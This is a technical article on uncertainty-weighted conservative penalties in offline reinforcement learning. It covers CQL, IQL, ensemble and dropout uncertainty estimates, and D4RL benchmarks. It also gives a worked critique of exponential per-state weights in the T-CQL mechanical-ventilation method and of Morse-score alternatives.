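# Uncertainty-weighted penalties in offline reinforcement learning

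## Offline learning and the penalty on unfamiliar actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from rewards. At each step the program observes a state $s$ (such as a robot's joint angles or a patient's vital signs), takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. A policy is the rule that picks an action in every state, and the aim is to find one that collects as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trying actions out, but in offline reinforcement learning it must learn a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, with no new interaction. Whatever chose the recorded actions, whether a doctor, a driver or an older controller, is called the behaviour policy. Offline learning suits medicine and driving, where an untrained policy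 could do damage and records already exist.

To improve on the behaviour policy, a learned policy must sometimes act differently from it, and the dataset may contain little or nothing about those actions. States and actions that are rare in the dataset or absent from it are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Most offline methods use a conservative penalty, a training term that lowers the values of actions the dataset does not support. A smaller group sets the strength of that penalty separately in each state, based on an estimate of the model's uncertainty there.

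### How one bad prediction spreads

The quantity at the centre of all these methods is the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$: the predicted total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy. Future rewards count a little less than present ones, through a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write as

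$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The value of an action, called its Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A neural network called the critic predicts Q-values. Training repeats the Bellman update, which computes this sum from the critic's current predictions and moves the prediction for the recorded state-action pair $(s,a)$ towards the result, called the target.

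Offline learning goes wrong at the maximum over $a'$. Suppose there are three states in a row, with invented numbers and $\gamma = 0.9$. In state 3, the dataset contains only the action "walk", which earns 5 and ends the episode. A second action, "jump", is also possible. Its true value is 1, but the critic has no data on it and happens to output 9. In state 2, the program can stop and earn 6, or go on to state 3 for no immediate reward. State 1 leads to state 2, also for no reward.

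| | True best value | Value after the Bellman update | What the resulting policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| State 2 | 6 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| State 1 | 5.4 | 7.29 | 0.81 |

In state 2 the data are perfect, and the right choice is to stop and take the certain 6. But the maximum in state 3 is the mistaken estimate of 9, so going on looks worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The policy therefore continues to state 3, where it jumps and gets only 1. The error about one untried action has changed the decision in state 2 and inflated the value of state 1.

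The target can be too high even when the critic is unbiased. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 3, and the critic's predictions are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2. The target uses the largest of the ten predictions, which will be about 6.1 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of untried actions.

Online, the program would correct the mistake by jumping, collecting 1 and lowering its prediction. Offline, it cannot try the jump, and Levine and colleagues explain that the errors accumulate with every round of training. They add that training evaluates the critic only at recorded states, though the actions may be unrecorded. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the policy runs in the world. Their tutorial reproduces an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the policy's return first rises with training and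 then collapses. More data did not generally prevent the collapse, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

Predicted values can far exceed the returns a policy achieves. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap on a dataset from a simulated one-legged hopper, where even an expert's return is a few thousand. The minimum of two critics' predictions was too high by about 26 trillion, and the minimum of twenty was still too high by 885,000.

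### The CQL loss

The remedy in that paper, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), has become the standard method with one penalty weight for all states. It trains the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \hat\pi_\beta}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

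Here $D$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy as the records show it, and $\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q$ the Bellman target.

The last term is the Bellman error, the squared gap between prediction and target. It covers only recorded actions and ties their values to the observed rewards. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest Q-value in each state. The subtracted term raises the Q-value of the recorded action. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of these two terms relative to the Bellman error.

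In state 3 of the example, the predictions are 5 for walking and 9 for jumping, so the log-sum-exp is 9.02 and the bracket is 4.02. About 98% of the downward push applies to the prediction for jumping. Once that prediction has fallen to 1, the bracket is 0.02 and the push has nearly stopped. The penalty is therefore largest in the dangerous case, where an unrecorded action looks better than the recorded one.

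Without the subtracted term, the loss lowers the values of all actions. Kumar and colleagues tested this version on the hopper dataset, where its predictions fell 156.7 below the true return, compared with 7.5 for the full loss. However, the full loss has a weaker guarantee. For a large enough $\alpha$, it gives a lower bound on the policy's value averaged over its actions, but it may overestimate the values of individual recorded actions.

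If the policy picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, the bracket also equals the negative log-probability of the recorded action. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to connect CQL with methods that constrain the policy directly. Increasing $\alpha$ therefore makes the policy imitate the recorded actions more closely, and a policy that only imitates cannot be much better than the behaviour policy.

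### Expectiles, another dial

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, has no penalty on unseen actions because value learning never asks the critic about them. IQL adds a second network, $V(s)$, for the value of a state, and fits it to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf 1\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

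When $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V(s)$ settles at the mean of the action values in the data. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, underestimating an action's value counts more than overestimating it, so $V(s)$ rises. The value it settles on is called the $\tau$-expectile. If the dataset holds two actions in a state equally often, worth 2 and 6, the expectile is $2 + 4\tau$, which gives 4 at $\tau = 0.5$, 4.8 at 0.7 and 5.6 at 0.9 (own calculation). As $\tau$ nears 1, the expectile approaches 6, the best value in the data. An untried action with a predicted value of 9 has no effect on $V(s)$, because only actions in the dataset are used to fit it.

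The critic then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ separate because an expectile taken directly over the targets would also favour lucky transitions, where a mediocre action happened to lead somewhere good. Instead, they take the expectile over actions only and let the critic average over outcomes. Finally, the policy learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds $V(s)$.

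The parameter $\tau$ also controls conservatism, but unlike with $\alpha$, raising it makes the method less cautious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the upper expectile as approximating better-than-average actions while staying within what the dataset supports. However, in the ablations of *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high expectile cut IQL's total return by 16.2%, perhaps because taking a near-maximum over noisy predictions brings back some of the bias described above. Like $\alpha$ in CQL, $\tau$ is the same for every state.

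### The case for a weight per state

Real datasets cover some situations far better than others. An intensive-care database may hold thousands of hours of routine patients and only a few hours of a rare complication. Luo and colleagues note that when a single coefficient is used for all the data, a weak one leaves the overestimation in place, while a strong one reduces learning to imitation and loses the improvement that Bellman updates could have brought. They prefer to rely on those updates where data are dense and tighten the constraint where data are sparse.

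In CQL's theory, the most demanding state determines the penalty weight $\alpha$ for all the others. Kumar and colleagues' proof of their lower bound requires $\alpha$ to exceed a quantity that contains a maximum over states of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times state $s$ occurs in the dataset, times a factor for how far the policy departs from the dataset. If that factor is the same for both, a state with 4 visits needs a weight fifty times larger than a state with 10,000 visits (own calculation), and the larger weight applies to both. In practice, Kumar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ automatically on the continuous-control tasks and fixed it by hand on the others, but always used one number for all states.

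The alternative is to replace $\alpha$ with a penalty weight $\alpha(s)$. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a weight that grows exponentially with an uncertainty estimate, arguing that CQL's uniform penalty often makes policies overly conservative. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that CQL "equally penalizes the OOD actions".

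That complaint is slightly unfair, because the penalty varies even though its weight is uniform, as the example of state 3 showed. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets CQL as having an implicit uncertainty of $\pi(a|s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) - 1$, which is large when the policy favours an action that the behaviour policy seldom took. The real argument for adding an uncertainty estimate is that this ratio does not account for the amount of evidence. An action that makes up half the records in a state gets the same ratio whether there are two records or two thousand.

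A per-state weight does not have to come from uncertainty. Luo and colleagues train a network to output a coefficient that rises where the learned policy gives the recorded actions too little probability, without estimating the critic's error. The case for varying the weight is therefore stronger than the case for any one way of setting it. An uncertainty estimate can also be too low in an unfamiliar state, which makes the penalty weak just where it is needed.

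### Two kinds of not knowing

If a drug helps half the patients and does nothing for the rest, its outcome for any one patient is uncertain, however many records there are. Statisticians call this randomness in the environment aleatoric uncertainty. If only two patients have received a drug, its average effect is also uncertain, but this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. A conservative penalty should respond to epistemic uncertainty. A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty favors safe outcomes, which may be reasonable in a hospital but has nothing to do with gaps in the data.

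Epistemic uncertainty is hard to separate from aleatoric uncertainty, partly because noisier outcomes make the mean harder to estimate. The average of $n$ outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so a hundred records with $\sigma = 10$ estimate the mean no more precisely than a single record with $\sigma = 1$. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that ensembles of critics often conflate the two kinds. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the spread that a policy network learns for its own actions reflects only aleatoric uncertainty and is often overconfident when the data shift.

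A large dataset does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty either. Chenreddy and Delage illustrate this with a machine that wears out over ten states. At each step, the operator decides whether to replace it or run it longer. A cautious operator replaces machines early and leaves almost no records of badly worn ones, so even a million more records from the same operator would barely reduce the uncertainty about them.

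### Three ways to compute an estimate

The uncertainty estimate $u(s)$ is a method's numerical measure of epistemic uncertainty in state $s$. Many methods compute it for a state and action together, $u(s,a)$. They can then get $u(s)$ by averaging $u(s,a)$ over actions, or by using its value at the action the policy would choose.

The commonest recipe trains several critics and measures how much they differ. Bai and colleagues train $K$ of them and use the standard deviation of their predictions,

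$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\tfrac1K \textstyle\sum_{k} \big(Q^k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean. This is ensemble disagreement. The networks start from different random weights. On recorded actions the data pull them all to similar values, while on untried actions nothing does, and they drift apart. Strictly, each critic should also train on its own random resample of the data, but Levine and colleagues report that different starting weights alone work about as well. The mean minus a multiple of the disagreement is a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious value. Taking the minimum of $N$ critics comes to nearly the same thing. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, give a formula for the implied multiple when predictions follow a bell curve. It works out at 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten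 and 3.03 for five hundred (own calculation), so extra caution bought this way gets expensive fast. They did need 500 critics for stable learning on the medium-quality hopper dataset, which fits the failure of twenty in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. The cause they found was that critics tend to slope the same way around a recorded action, and then they agree about nearby untried actions without any evidence. A training term that pushes the slopes apart cut the ensemble to as little as a tenth.

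Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step, can be used to estimate uncertainty without training an ensemble. In *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) leave dropout on when the critic makes predictions, run the same input through 100 times and measure how the outputs vary. Their formula for the total variance adds a constant $\sigma^2$, for noise in the data, to the variance across the $T$ passes, $\frac1T\sum_t \hat Q_t^2 - (\frac1T\sum_t \hat Q_t)^2$. They use only the variance across passes as the model's uncertainty. On a simulated moon lander, it was higher in regions whose data they had deleted. This method needs less training and memory than an ensemble, but all the passes share one set of trained weights and so may make the same mistakes.

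A density or distance score measures how much data lies near a state-action pair, without using the critic's predictions. With a short list of states and actions, one can count the records of each pair. In continuous spaces, one can instead fit a density model to the dataset or measure the distance to the nearest recorded neighbours. Theorists favour a version that describes each pair by a feature vector $\phi$, combines the recorded vectors in a matrix $\Lambda = \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I$, and uses $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ as the score. Bai and colleagues explain that $\Lambda$ acts as a kind of count. When every pair has its own feature, the score reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of records of that pair (own calculation). With $\lambda = 1$, a pair with 99 records gets a tenth of the score of a pair with none. Such a score measures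 unfamiliarity, which is not quite the same as error, because a critic may predict well for an action just outside the data or badly for one inside it. The score also depends on the choice of features.

### Subtract, multiply or down-weight

Methods also differ in what they do with the number once they have it.

The most direct way to apply the penalty is to subtract it from the value. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic version, in which the critic trains on the Bellman target minus $\alpha\,u(s,a)$. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the mean and standard deviation of the two critics that most methods already keep. It then chooses the actions that enter the target by their lower confidence bound, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose that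 in state 3 jumping has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4, while walking has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a multiple of 2, jumping drops to 1 and walking to 4, so the policy walks. Bai and colleagues found that subtracting the penalty from the targets of recorded transitions was not enough to control values elsewhere, so they also train the critics on untried actions, using the current prediction minus a penalty as the target.

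The multiplicative approach keeps the CQL loss and multiplies its bracketed term by $\alpha(s)$. The log-sum-exp still determines which action's value to lower, and the uncertainty estimate sets how strongly to lower it in that state. If the recorded action's value is already well above the rest, the bracketed term is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect.

Down-weighting changes how much a training sample counts. Wu and colleagues divide the Bellman error by the variance of its target, so in state 3 a target built on jumping (variance 16) would count 1/64 as much as one built on walking (variance 0.25). Bad targets then do less harm to the critic, but this step does not directly lower the value of jumping. The method also applies a similar weight when it trains the policy, in addition to an existing constraint that keeps the policy near the data.

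A bad uncertainty estimate harms some of these uses more than others. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) tried subtracting the estimate directly but preferred adding a penalty term to the loss, because a rough estimate can hurt performance. In its tests, one subtracting variant was not pessimistic enough in one case and too pessimistic in another. The subtracting variants ran on top of CQL, and the paper credits CQL with most of their good results, so the comparison is only weak evidence about subtraction itself.

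### Ranking and scale

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated when its size matches the size of the actual error. This requires both the correct ranking, so that inputs with larger errors get larger estimates, and the correct scale, so that an estimate of 4 goes with errors of about 4.

The size of the disagreements can change the policy's choice even when their ranking stays the same. Halving both disagreements in state 3 gives 2 for jumping and 0.25 for walking, so jumping is still by far the more uncertain action. But the lower confidence bounds become 5 for jumping and 4.5 for walking, so the policy now jumps.

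If the uncertainty estimate is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger multiple corrects the penalty. But finding the right multiple normally requires running candidate policies in the environment, which the offline setting forbids. The multiple also doesn't carry over from one problem to the next because, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. A worse case is an estimate that is about right on familiar inputs but too small on unfamiliar ones. No single multiple fixes this, and data resembling the training set will not reveal it. Exponential weights make errors more serious, since a fixed error in $u(s)$ multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor.

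In their tutorial, Levine and colleagues considered calibrated uncertainty estimates very hard to obtain with deep networks, and gave this as a reason explicit uncertainty methods had lagged behind policy constraints and conservative penalties by 2020. Uncertainty estimates had worked well in online exploration, but they can be less accurate there, because an agent that overestimates its uncertainty about an action loses some time trying it and then corrects the estimate. Offline, overestimating uncertainty blocks learning, and underestimating it lets the policy exploit errors. The tutorial also lists how to adjust the degree of conservatism dynamically as an important open question.

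### The D4RL tasks

Most comparisons of these methods use D4RL, a 2020 collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets. D4RL scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Scores can exceed 100; Kumar and colleagues report 153.9 for CQL on one expert dataset.

In the best-known tasks, three simulated robots called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d learn to move forward. Each task has several datasets, named for the policy that produced them. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" combines medium and expert data. "Medium-replay", which early papers call "mixed", contains all the data collected while a policy was learning. Expert data are good but narrow, while replay data are broad and uneven, which is the situation a per-state weight is meant for. CQL also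 improved most over older methods on mixtures. On walker2d with random and expert data combined, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 2.7.

The other task families are harder. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze by joining pieces of recorded routes, and there may be no recording of the whole route. Adroit uses a robotic hand with 24 joints and limited data from human demonstrations. In Kitchen, a robot arm must handle several objects in order. CQL scored 74.0 on the simplest maze and about 15 on the largest, where every other method in the comparison scored 0. CQL's two variants scored 0.20 and 0.35 on the Adroit task of moving a ball to a target, using human data.

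## Exponential penalty weights, worked through

Transformer-based CQL (T-CQL), the ventilation method that Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses exponential weighting in its simplest form. It multiplies CQL's penalty in each state by $\alpha_0\exp(\beta u)$, where $u$ is an uncertainty estimate from the critic's own network. Whether this helps depends on what $u$ measures and how training changes it, and there are problems with both.

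### From a patient's history to a weight

T-CQL treats the last $L$ readings of a patient as one state, $\mathbf S = (s_{t-L+1},\dots,s_t)$. Each reading covers two hours. The weight comes out of four steps:

1. A Transformer encoder, a network in which the output at each position of a sequence can depend on all the others, turns the window into $L$ vectors $H_1,\dots,H_L$, one per time step.
2. The critic joins the latest vector to the average of all $L$, and a small network turns the result into one Q-value for each possible ventilator setting.
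3. A separate linear output, the uncertainty head, turns each vector into a single number, $\psi(H_i) = w\cdot H_i + b$.
4. The variance of these $L$ numbers is the uncertainty estimate, and its exponential sets the penalty weight:

$$u(\mathbf S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\psi(H_1),\dots,\psi(H_L)\big), \qquad \alpha(\mathbf S) = \alpha_0\, e^{\beta u(\mathbf S)}.$$

The penalty itself is close to the one in CQL:

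$$\ell(\mathbf S) = \tau \log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(\mathbf S,a)/\tau\big) - Q(\mathbf S, a_{\text{data}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{data}}$ is the setting the clinician chose, and $\tau$ is a temperature, unrelated to the expectile in IQL. The lower it is, the closer the first term comes to the plain maximum. The full objective adds up three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\big[(Q(\mathbf S,a) - y)^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[\alpha_0 e^{\beta u(\mathbf S)}\,\ell(\mathbf S)\big] + \lambda_{\text{sc}}\,\mathbb E\big[(Q(\mathbf S,a) - Q(\mathbf S_{\text{short}},a))^2\big].$$

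The first part is the Bellman error, with target $y$. The last part is a consistency term, which penalises the critic if its prediction changes when one step of the window is missing. Yu and colleagues add it to make the critic less sensitive to noise in the history. As they define it, the missing step is the most recent one, so the term also discourages the critic from relying on the patient's current reading.

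When $u$ is zero, the weight is $\alpha_0$ and the penalty is the same as in ordinary CQL. Yu and colleagues intend the penalty to stay mild in familiar states and grow steeply in rare ones.

### Small errors, large factors

The illustrative values here are $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The table shows the weight for three values of $u$ and how it changes when the estimate is wrong (own calculation).

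| Correct $u$ | Correct weight | Weight if $u$ comes out 0.5 too high | Weight if $u$ comes out half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 403 | 1,097 | 20 |

An additive error $\delta$ multiplies the weight by a fixed factor, because $e^{\beta(u+\delta)} = e^{\beta\delta}\,e^{\beta u}$. In the third column that factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7, in every row. A scale error is worse. If the estimate is $c$ times its correct size, the weight becomes $\alpha_0 e^{\beta c u}$, which raises the ratio $\alpha/\alpha_0$ to the power $c$. With $c = 1/2$, each weight falls to its square root, which barely changes a weight of 1.2 but reduces a weight of 403 by 95%. Neither error changes the ranking of the states.

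Scale errors are easy to make here because $u$ is a variance. Doubling every weight in the uncertainty head quadruples $u$, which raises the penalty weight of a state that had $u = 1$ from 7.4 to 2,981. The value of $\beta$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the head.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed CQL weight. A weight of 403 is about forty times the top of that range, and it affects the recorded action as well as the others. Suppose that in state 3 of the earlier example, the predicted value of walking, the recorded action, is already 4 above that of jumping. The penalty still pushes walking's value up in proportion to $\alpha$, while the Bellman error pulls it back towards its target. At a weight of 1.2, the two balance when walking's value is 0.01 above the target. At 403, they balance at 3.6 above it, when the true value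 is 5 (own calculation, with $\tau = 1$). The upward push weakens as jumping's value falls further, but until then the critic overvalues the recorded action. Bellman updates carry the excess to earlier states, so a very large weight can cause some of the overestimation that the penalty is meant to prevent.

Exponential weighting also lets a single state dominate a training batch. Suppose a batch holds 256 states, of which 255 have $u = 0.1$ and one has $u = 3$. The 255 states have a total weight of 311, and the one with $u = 3$ has a weight of 403, or 56% of the sum. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum\alpha)^2/\sum\alpha^2$, gives 3.1 for this batch (own calculation), so the penalty's gradient is about as noisy as if the batch held three states. If one state in a thousand has $u = 3$, nearly a quarter of all batches will contain at least one, and the penalty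 will jump in those batches.

If the unusual state is one where the critic is badly wrong, this concentration could be worth the noise. That depends on whether $u$ identifies such states.

### What variance across time steps measures

T-CQL compares one network's outputs across successive time steps of a patient's history, whereas ensemble disagreement compares several networks' outputs on the same input. Yu and colleagues interpret high variance across the time steps as model uncertainty, but the outputs can also vary because the patient's condition has changed.

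Two patients each have a window of four readings (own example). The first is recovering from routine surgery, and staff are steadily reducing the ventilator support. The dataset holds thousands of such recoveries. The head's outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so $u$ is 1.25 and the weight, with $\beta = 2$, is 12. The second patient has a rare lung disease that the dataset barely covers, but has been stable for eight hours. The head's outputs are 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.1, so $u$ is 0.0025 and the weight is 1.005. The penalty is therefore about twelve times stronger for the first patient, even though the dataset covers that kind of case far better.

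The outputs for the second patient could also be 50.0, 50.1, 50.0 and 50.1. These would be far outside the usual range, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs might detect, but the variance would be the same. Shifting all the outputs equally has no effect on $u$.

Missing data make this worse. Yu and colleagues fill gaps in the records first by carrying the last measurement forward. A patient whom staff rarely measured will therefore look steady and tend to get a low $u$, even though less is known about them.

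By definition, more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Adding a thousand more routine recoveries to the dataset would give the critic better values for the first patient, but there is no reason for the head's outputs to stop varying over the window. $u$ is closer to a measure of volatility. In intensive care, volatility may well go along with rarity and larger errors, since patients who deteriorate quickly are less common and harder to predict. That would make $u$ a useful proxy, but it needs to be tested. Yu and colleagues did not test it in their comparisons on hospital records, because they compared T-CQL as a whole with other methods, so the encoder, the weight and the consistency term all changed together.

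### The loss pushes the estimate towards zero

The uncertainty head's weights $w$ enter the objective only through the penalty weight, so the head can learn only through that weight. The consequences follow from the published equations (my derivation).

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors $H_1,\dots,H_L$ over the window. The constant $b$ drops out of the variance, which leaves $u = w^\top C w$. The penalty $\ell$ is always positive when there are at least two actions, because the log-sum-exp term exceeds the largest Q-value and the recorded action's Q-value cannot be above the largest. The gradient of the objective with respect to the head is

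$$\nabla_w \mathcal L = \mathbb E\big[\,2\,\alpha_0\,\beta\, e^{\beta u}\,\ell\; C w\,\big].$$

The gradient's product with $w$ is $\mathbb E[2\alpha_0\beta e^{\beta u}\ell u]$, which is positive unless $u$ is zero on every training window, so gradient descent shrinks the head. For a given encoder and critic, the objective is also convex in $w$, so there is no other minimum. Shrinking the head reduces the positive penalty by lowering its weight, which is smallest at $u = 0$, where T-CQL is plain CQL with the fixed weight $\alpha_0$.

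The loss pushes down hardest on the highest uncertainty estimates. Per unit of penalty, the derivative with respect to $u$ is 807 at $u = 3$ and 2.4 at $u = 0.1$, so the extra caution disappears first in the states where the method is meant to apply it. How far the estimates fall in a finite run depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, but the loss has no term that would push them back up by penalizing low estimates where the critic is wrong.

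If the implementation stops the gradient at $u$, so that $u$ acts as a constant during the update, the head no longer collapses, but it no longer learns either, because no other term trains it. Its weights stay at their random starting values, and $u$ measures how much the encoder's vectors move along one random direction. Averaged over many random starts, this is proportional to their total movement, but a single start can be far from the average. When the vectors move mainly along one line and the starting weights follow a normal distribution, one start in ten gives a $u$ below 1.6% of the average, and another one in ten gives more than 2.7 times the average (own calculation). Two training runs could identify completely different patients as uncertain.

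The published description does not fully settle which case applies. The pseudocode updates the parameters with the gradient of the full loss, with no stop-gradient at $u$, and Yu and colleagues call the head "learned". Read literally, this is the case in which $u$ collapses. However, their list of trainable parts includes the embedding layers, the Transformer and the critic's output network, but not the head. If the head is fixed while the gradient still reaches the encoder, the encoder can lower the loss by keeping its vectors constant along $w$, so $u$ shrinks anyway. The code could also contain a stop-gradient that the pseudocode omits. None of these versions trains the head to recognise the critic's errors.

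Yu and colleagues also suggest using $u$ as a bedside warning. If the head collapsed, the warning would not appear for any patient.

Other methods with an adjustable weight train it with a separate objective. In the automatic version of CQL by Kumar and colleagues, the weight rises while the gap between the values of unrecorded and recorded actions exceeds a set target, so the weight is updated to increase the penalty and the critic to reduce it. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nests two steps, an inner one that updates the critic with the current coefficient and an outer one that adjusts the coefficient based on the updated critic. The outer objective favours higher policy values and penalises large changes in them. *ACL-QL* (2024) learns two functions that weight individual transitions and trains them with separate losses, one of which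 enforces a monotonic relationship. In *Bootstrap Ensemble Uncertainty for State-Adaptive Regularization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disagreement among an ensemble of critics measures the uncertainty, and a learned network turns it into a coefficient for each state. That network could still be badly trained, but it can't reduce the loss by making the critics agree.

### Clipping and normalising

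Capping the weight is the simplest protection against extreme values. With $\beta = 2$, capping $u$ at 1.15 keeps the weight at or below 10, the top of the usual range. In the batch of 256, the share of the unusual state then drops from 56% to 3%. But all states beyond the cap get the same weight, however unfamiliar they are. A cap also doesn't correct estimates that are too low, so the stable patient with the rare disease still gets a weight of 1.005.

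Dividing $u$ by its average over the dataset removes errors of scale, because any constant factor $c$ cancels out, but it can make the weights far larger. If the batch of 256 is typical, the average $u$ is 0.11, so the unusual state has a normalised value of 27 and a weight above $10^{23}$ (own calculation). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a normalised value of 16 and a weight of about $10^{14}$, which is also unusable. The normalised value therefore needs a bound. One option is to replace $u$ with its rank in the dataset, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This limits the weight to $e^2$, or 7.4, but states next to each other in the ranking get almost the same weight, even if one is much more unusual than the other. *UNIQ* instead passes a normalised estimate through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

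One can also normalise the weights themselves by dividing them by their batch average, which keeps the overall strength of the penalty constant. But a familiar state then has a weight of 1 in an ordinary batch and 0.44 in a batch that includes the unusual state.

Normalising does not fix the training problem either. With the average of $u$ fixed, the head can no longer lower the loss by shrinking $u$ everywhere, but it can still do so by moving the high estimates to states where $\ell$ is small (own derivation). In those states the recorded action already has the highest value by a wide margin, so the penalty is not needed. The weight would move away from the states where an unrecorded action looks better, which are the ones that need the penalty. A normalised estimate therefore still needs a stopped gradient and a head trained on something other than the penalty.

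### Where a weight cannot help

Even with a perfect estimate, a penalty weight has two limits, and both come from the form of the loss.

Training evaluates the weight only at states in the dataset. A state with four records can get a large weight, but a state with none never enters the loss, so the critic's predictions there depend on how the network generalises from other states. The penalty also applies only during training. If an unfamiliar patient arrives afterwards, a high $u$ can alert a doctor, but it does not make the policy more conservative.

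The second limit is that the penalty always favours the recorded action, whether or not it was a good one. Suppose a rare state appears once in the data, with an action worth 2. Another action is worth 6, and the critic has learned this correctly from similar states. The bracketed term is then 4.02, so a weight of 1.2 gives a penalty of 4.9 and a weight of 403 gives 1,621. At the larger weight, training will override the correct prediction until the critic assigns the recorded action the higher value.

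A larger weight means closer imitation, as the previous section showed, so an uncertainty weight makes the policy imitate most closely where the data has the fewest examples. That is defensible when the behaviour policy is a competent doctor, because even a single decision by that doctor is probably better than one based on an extrapolated Q-value. It makes less sense for data like D4RL's medium-replay sets, where some of the rare states may come from early in training, when the policy still acted badly.

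### Weights from Morse scores

Two methods avoid the collapse by training the uncertainty estimator on the dataset alone before training the policy. Both use a Morse neural network, which *Morse Neural Networks for Uncertainty Quantification* (Dherin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced to measure how close an input lies to the training data. The network's score $M$ is 1 on the data and falls towards 0 far from it, so it is one of the density and distance scores described earlier.

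For offline learning, the network $f$ receives a state and an action and tries to output the same action. Training rewards it for succeeding on recorded pairs and for failing on actions drawn at random. The score depends on how far the output misses:

$$M(s,a) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|f(s,a) - a\|^2\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a miss of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61 and a miss of 1 gives 0.14. The uncertainty estimate is $1 - M$. Unlike T-CQL's variance, it depends on the action as well as the state, so it can be high for an unusual action in a common state.

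Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, built an exponential weight on this score two years before T-CQL. They started from TD3-BC, a method that trains the policy to seek high Q-values and to imitate recorded actions, and they multiplied the imitation term by

$$e^{(1-M)/T} - 1,$$

where $M$ is the score of the policy's own action and $T$ is a temperature. The weight is zero on familiar actions. Because $1-M$ cannot exceed 1, the weight also has a ceiling. At $T = 0.5$, which matches the $\beta = 2$ of the examples above, it is 6.4.

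They derive the exponential from a constrained problem in which the policy minimises its uncertainty while staying close to the behaviour policy. The usual solution is a factor that falls with uncertainty, $e^{-(1-M)/T}$, but theirs rises because the constraint enters with the opposite sign (own derivation). A rising weight is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't follow from the stated problem. Yu and colleagues give no derivation for theirs.

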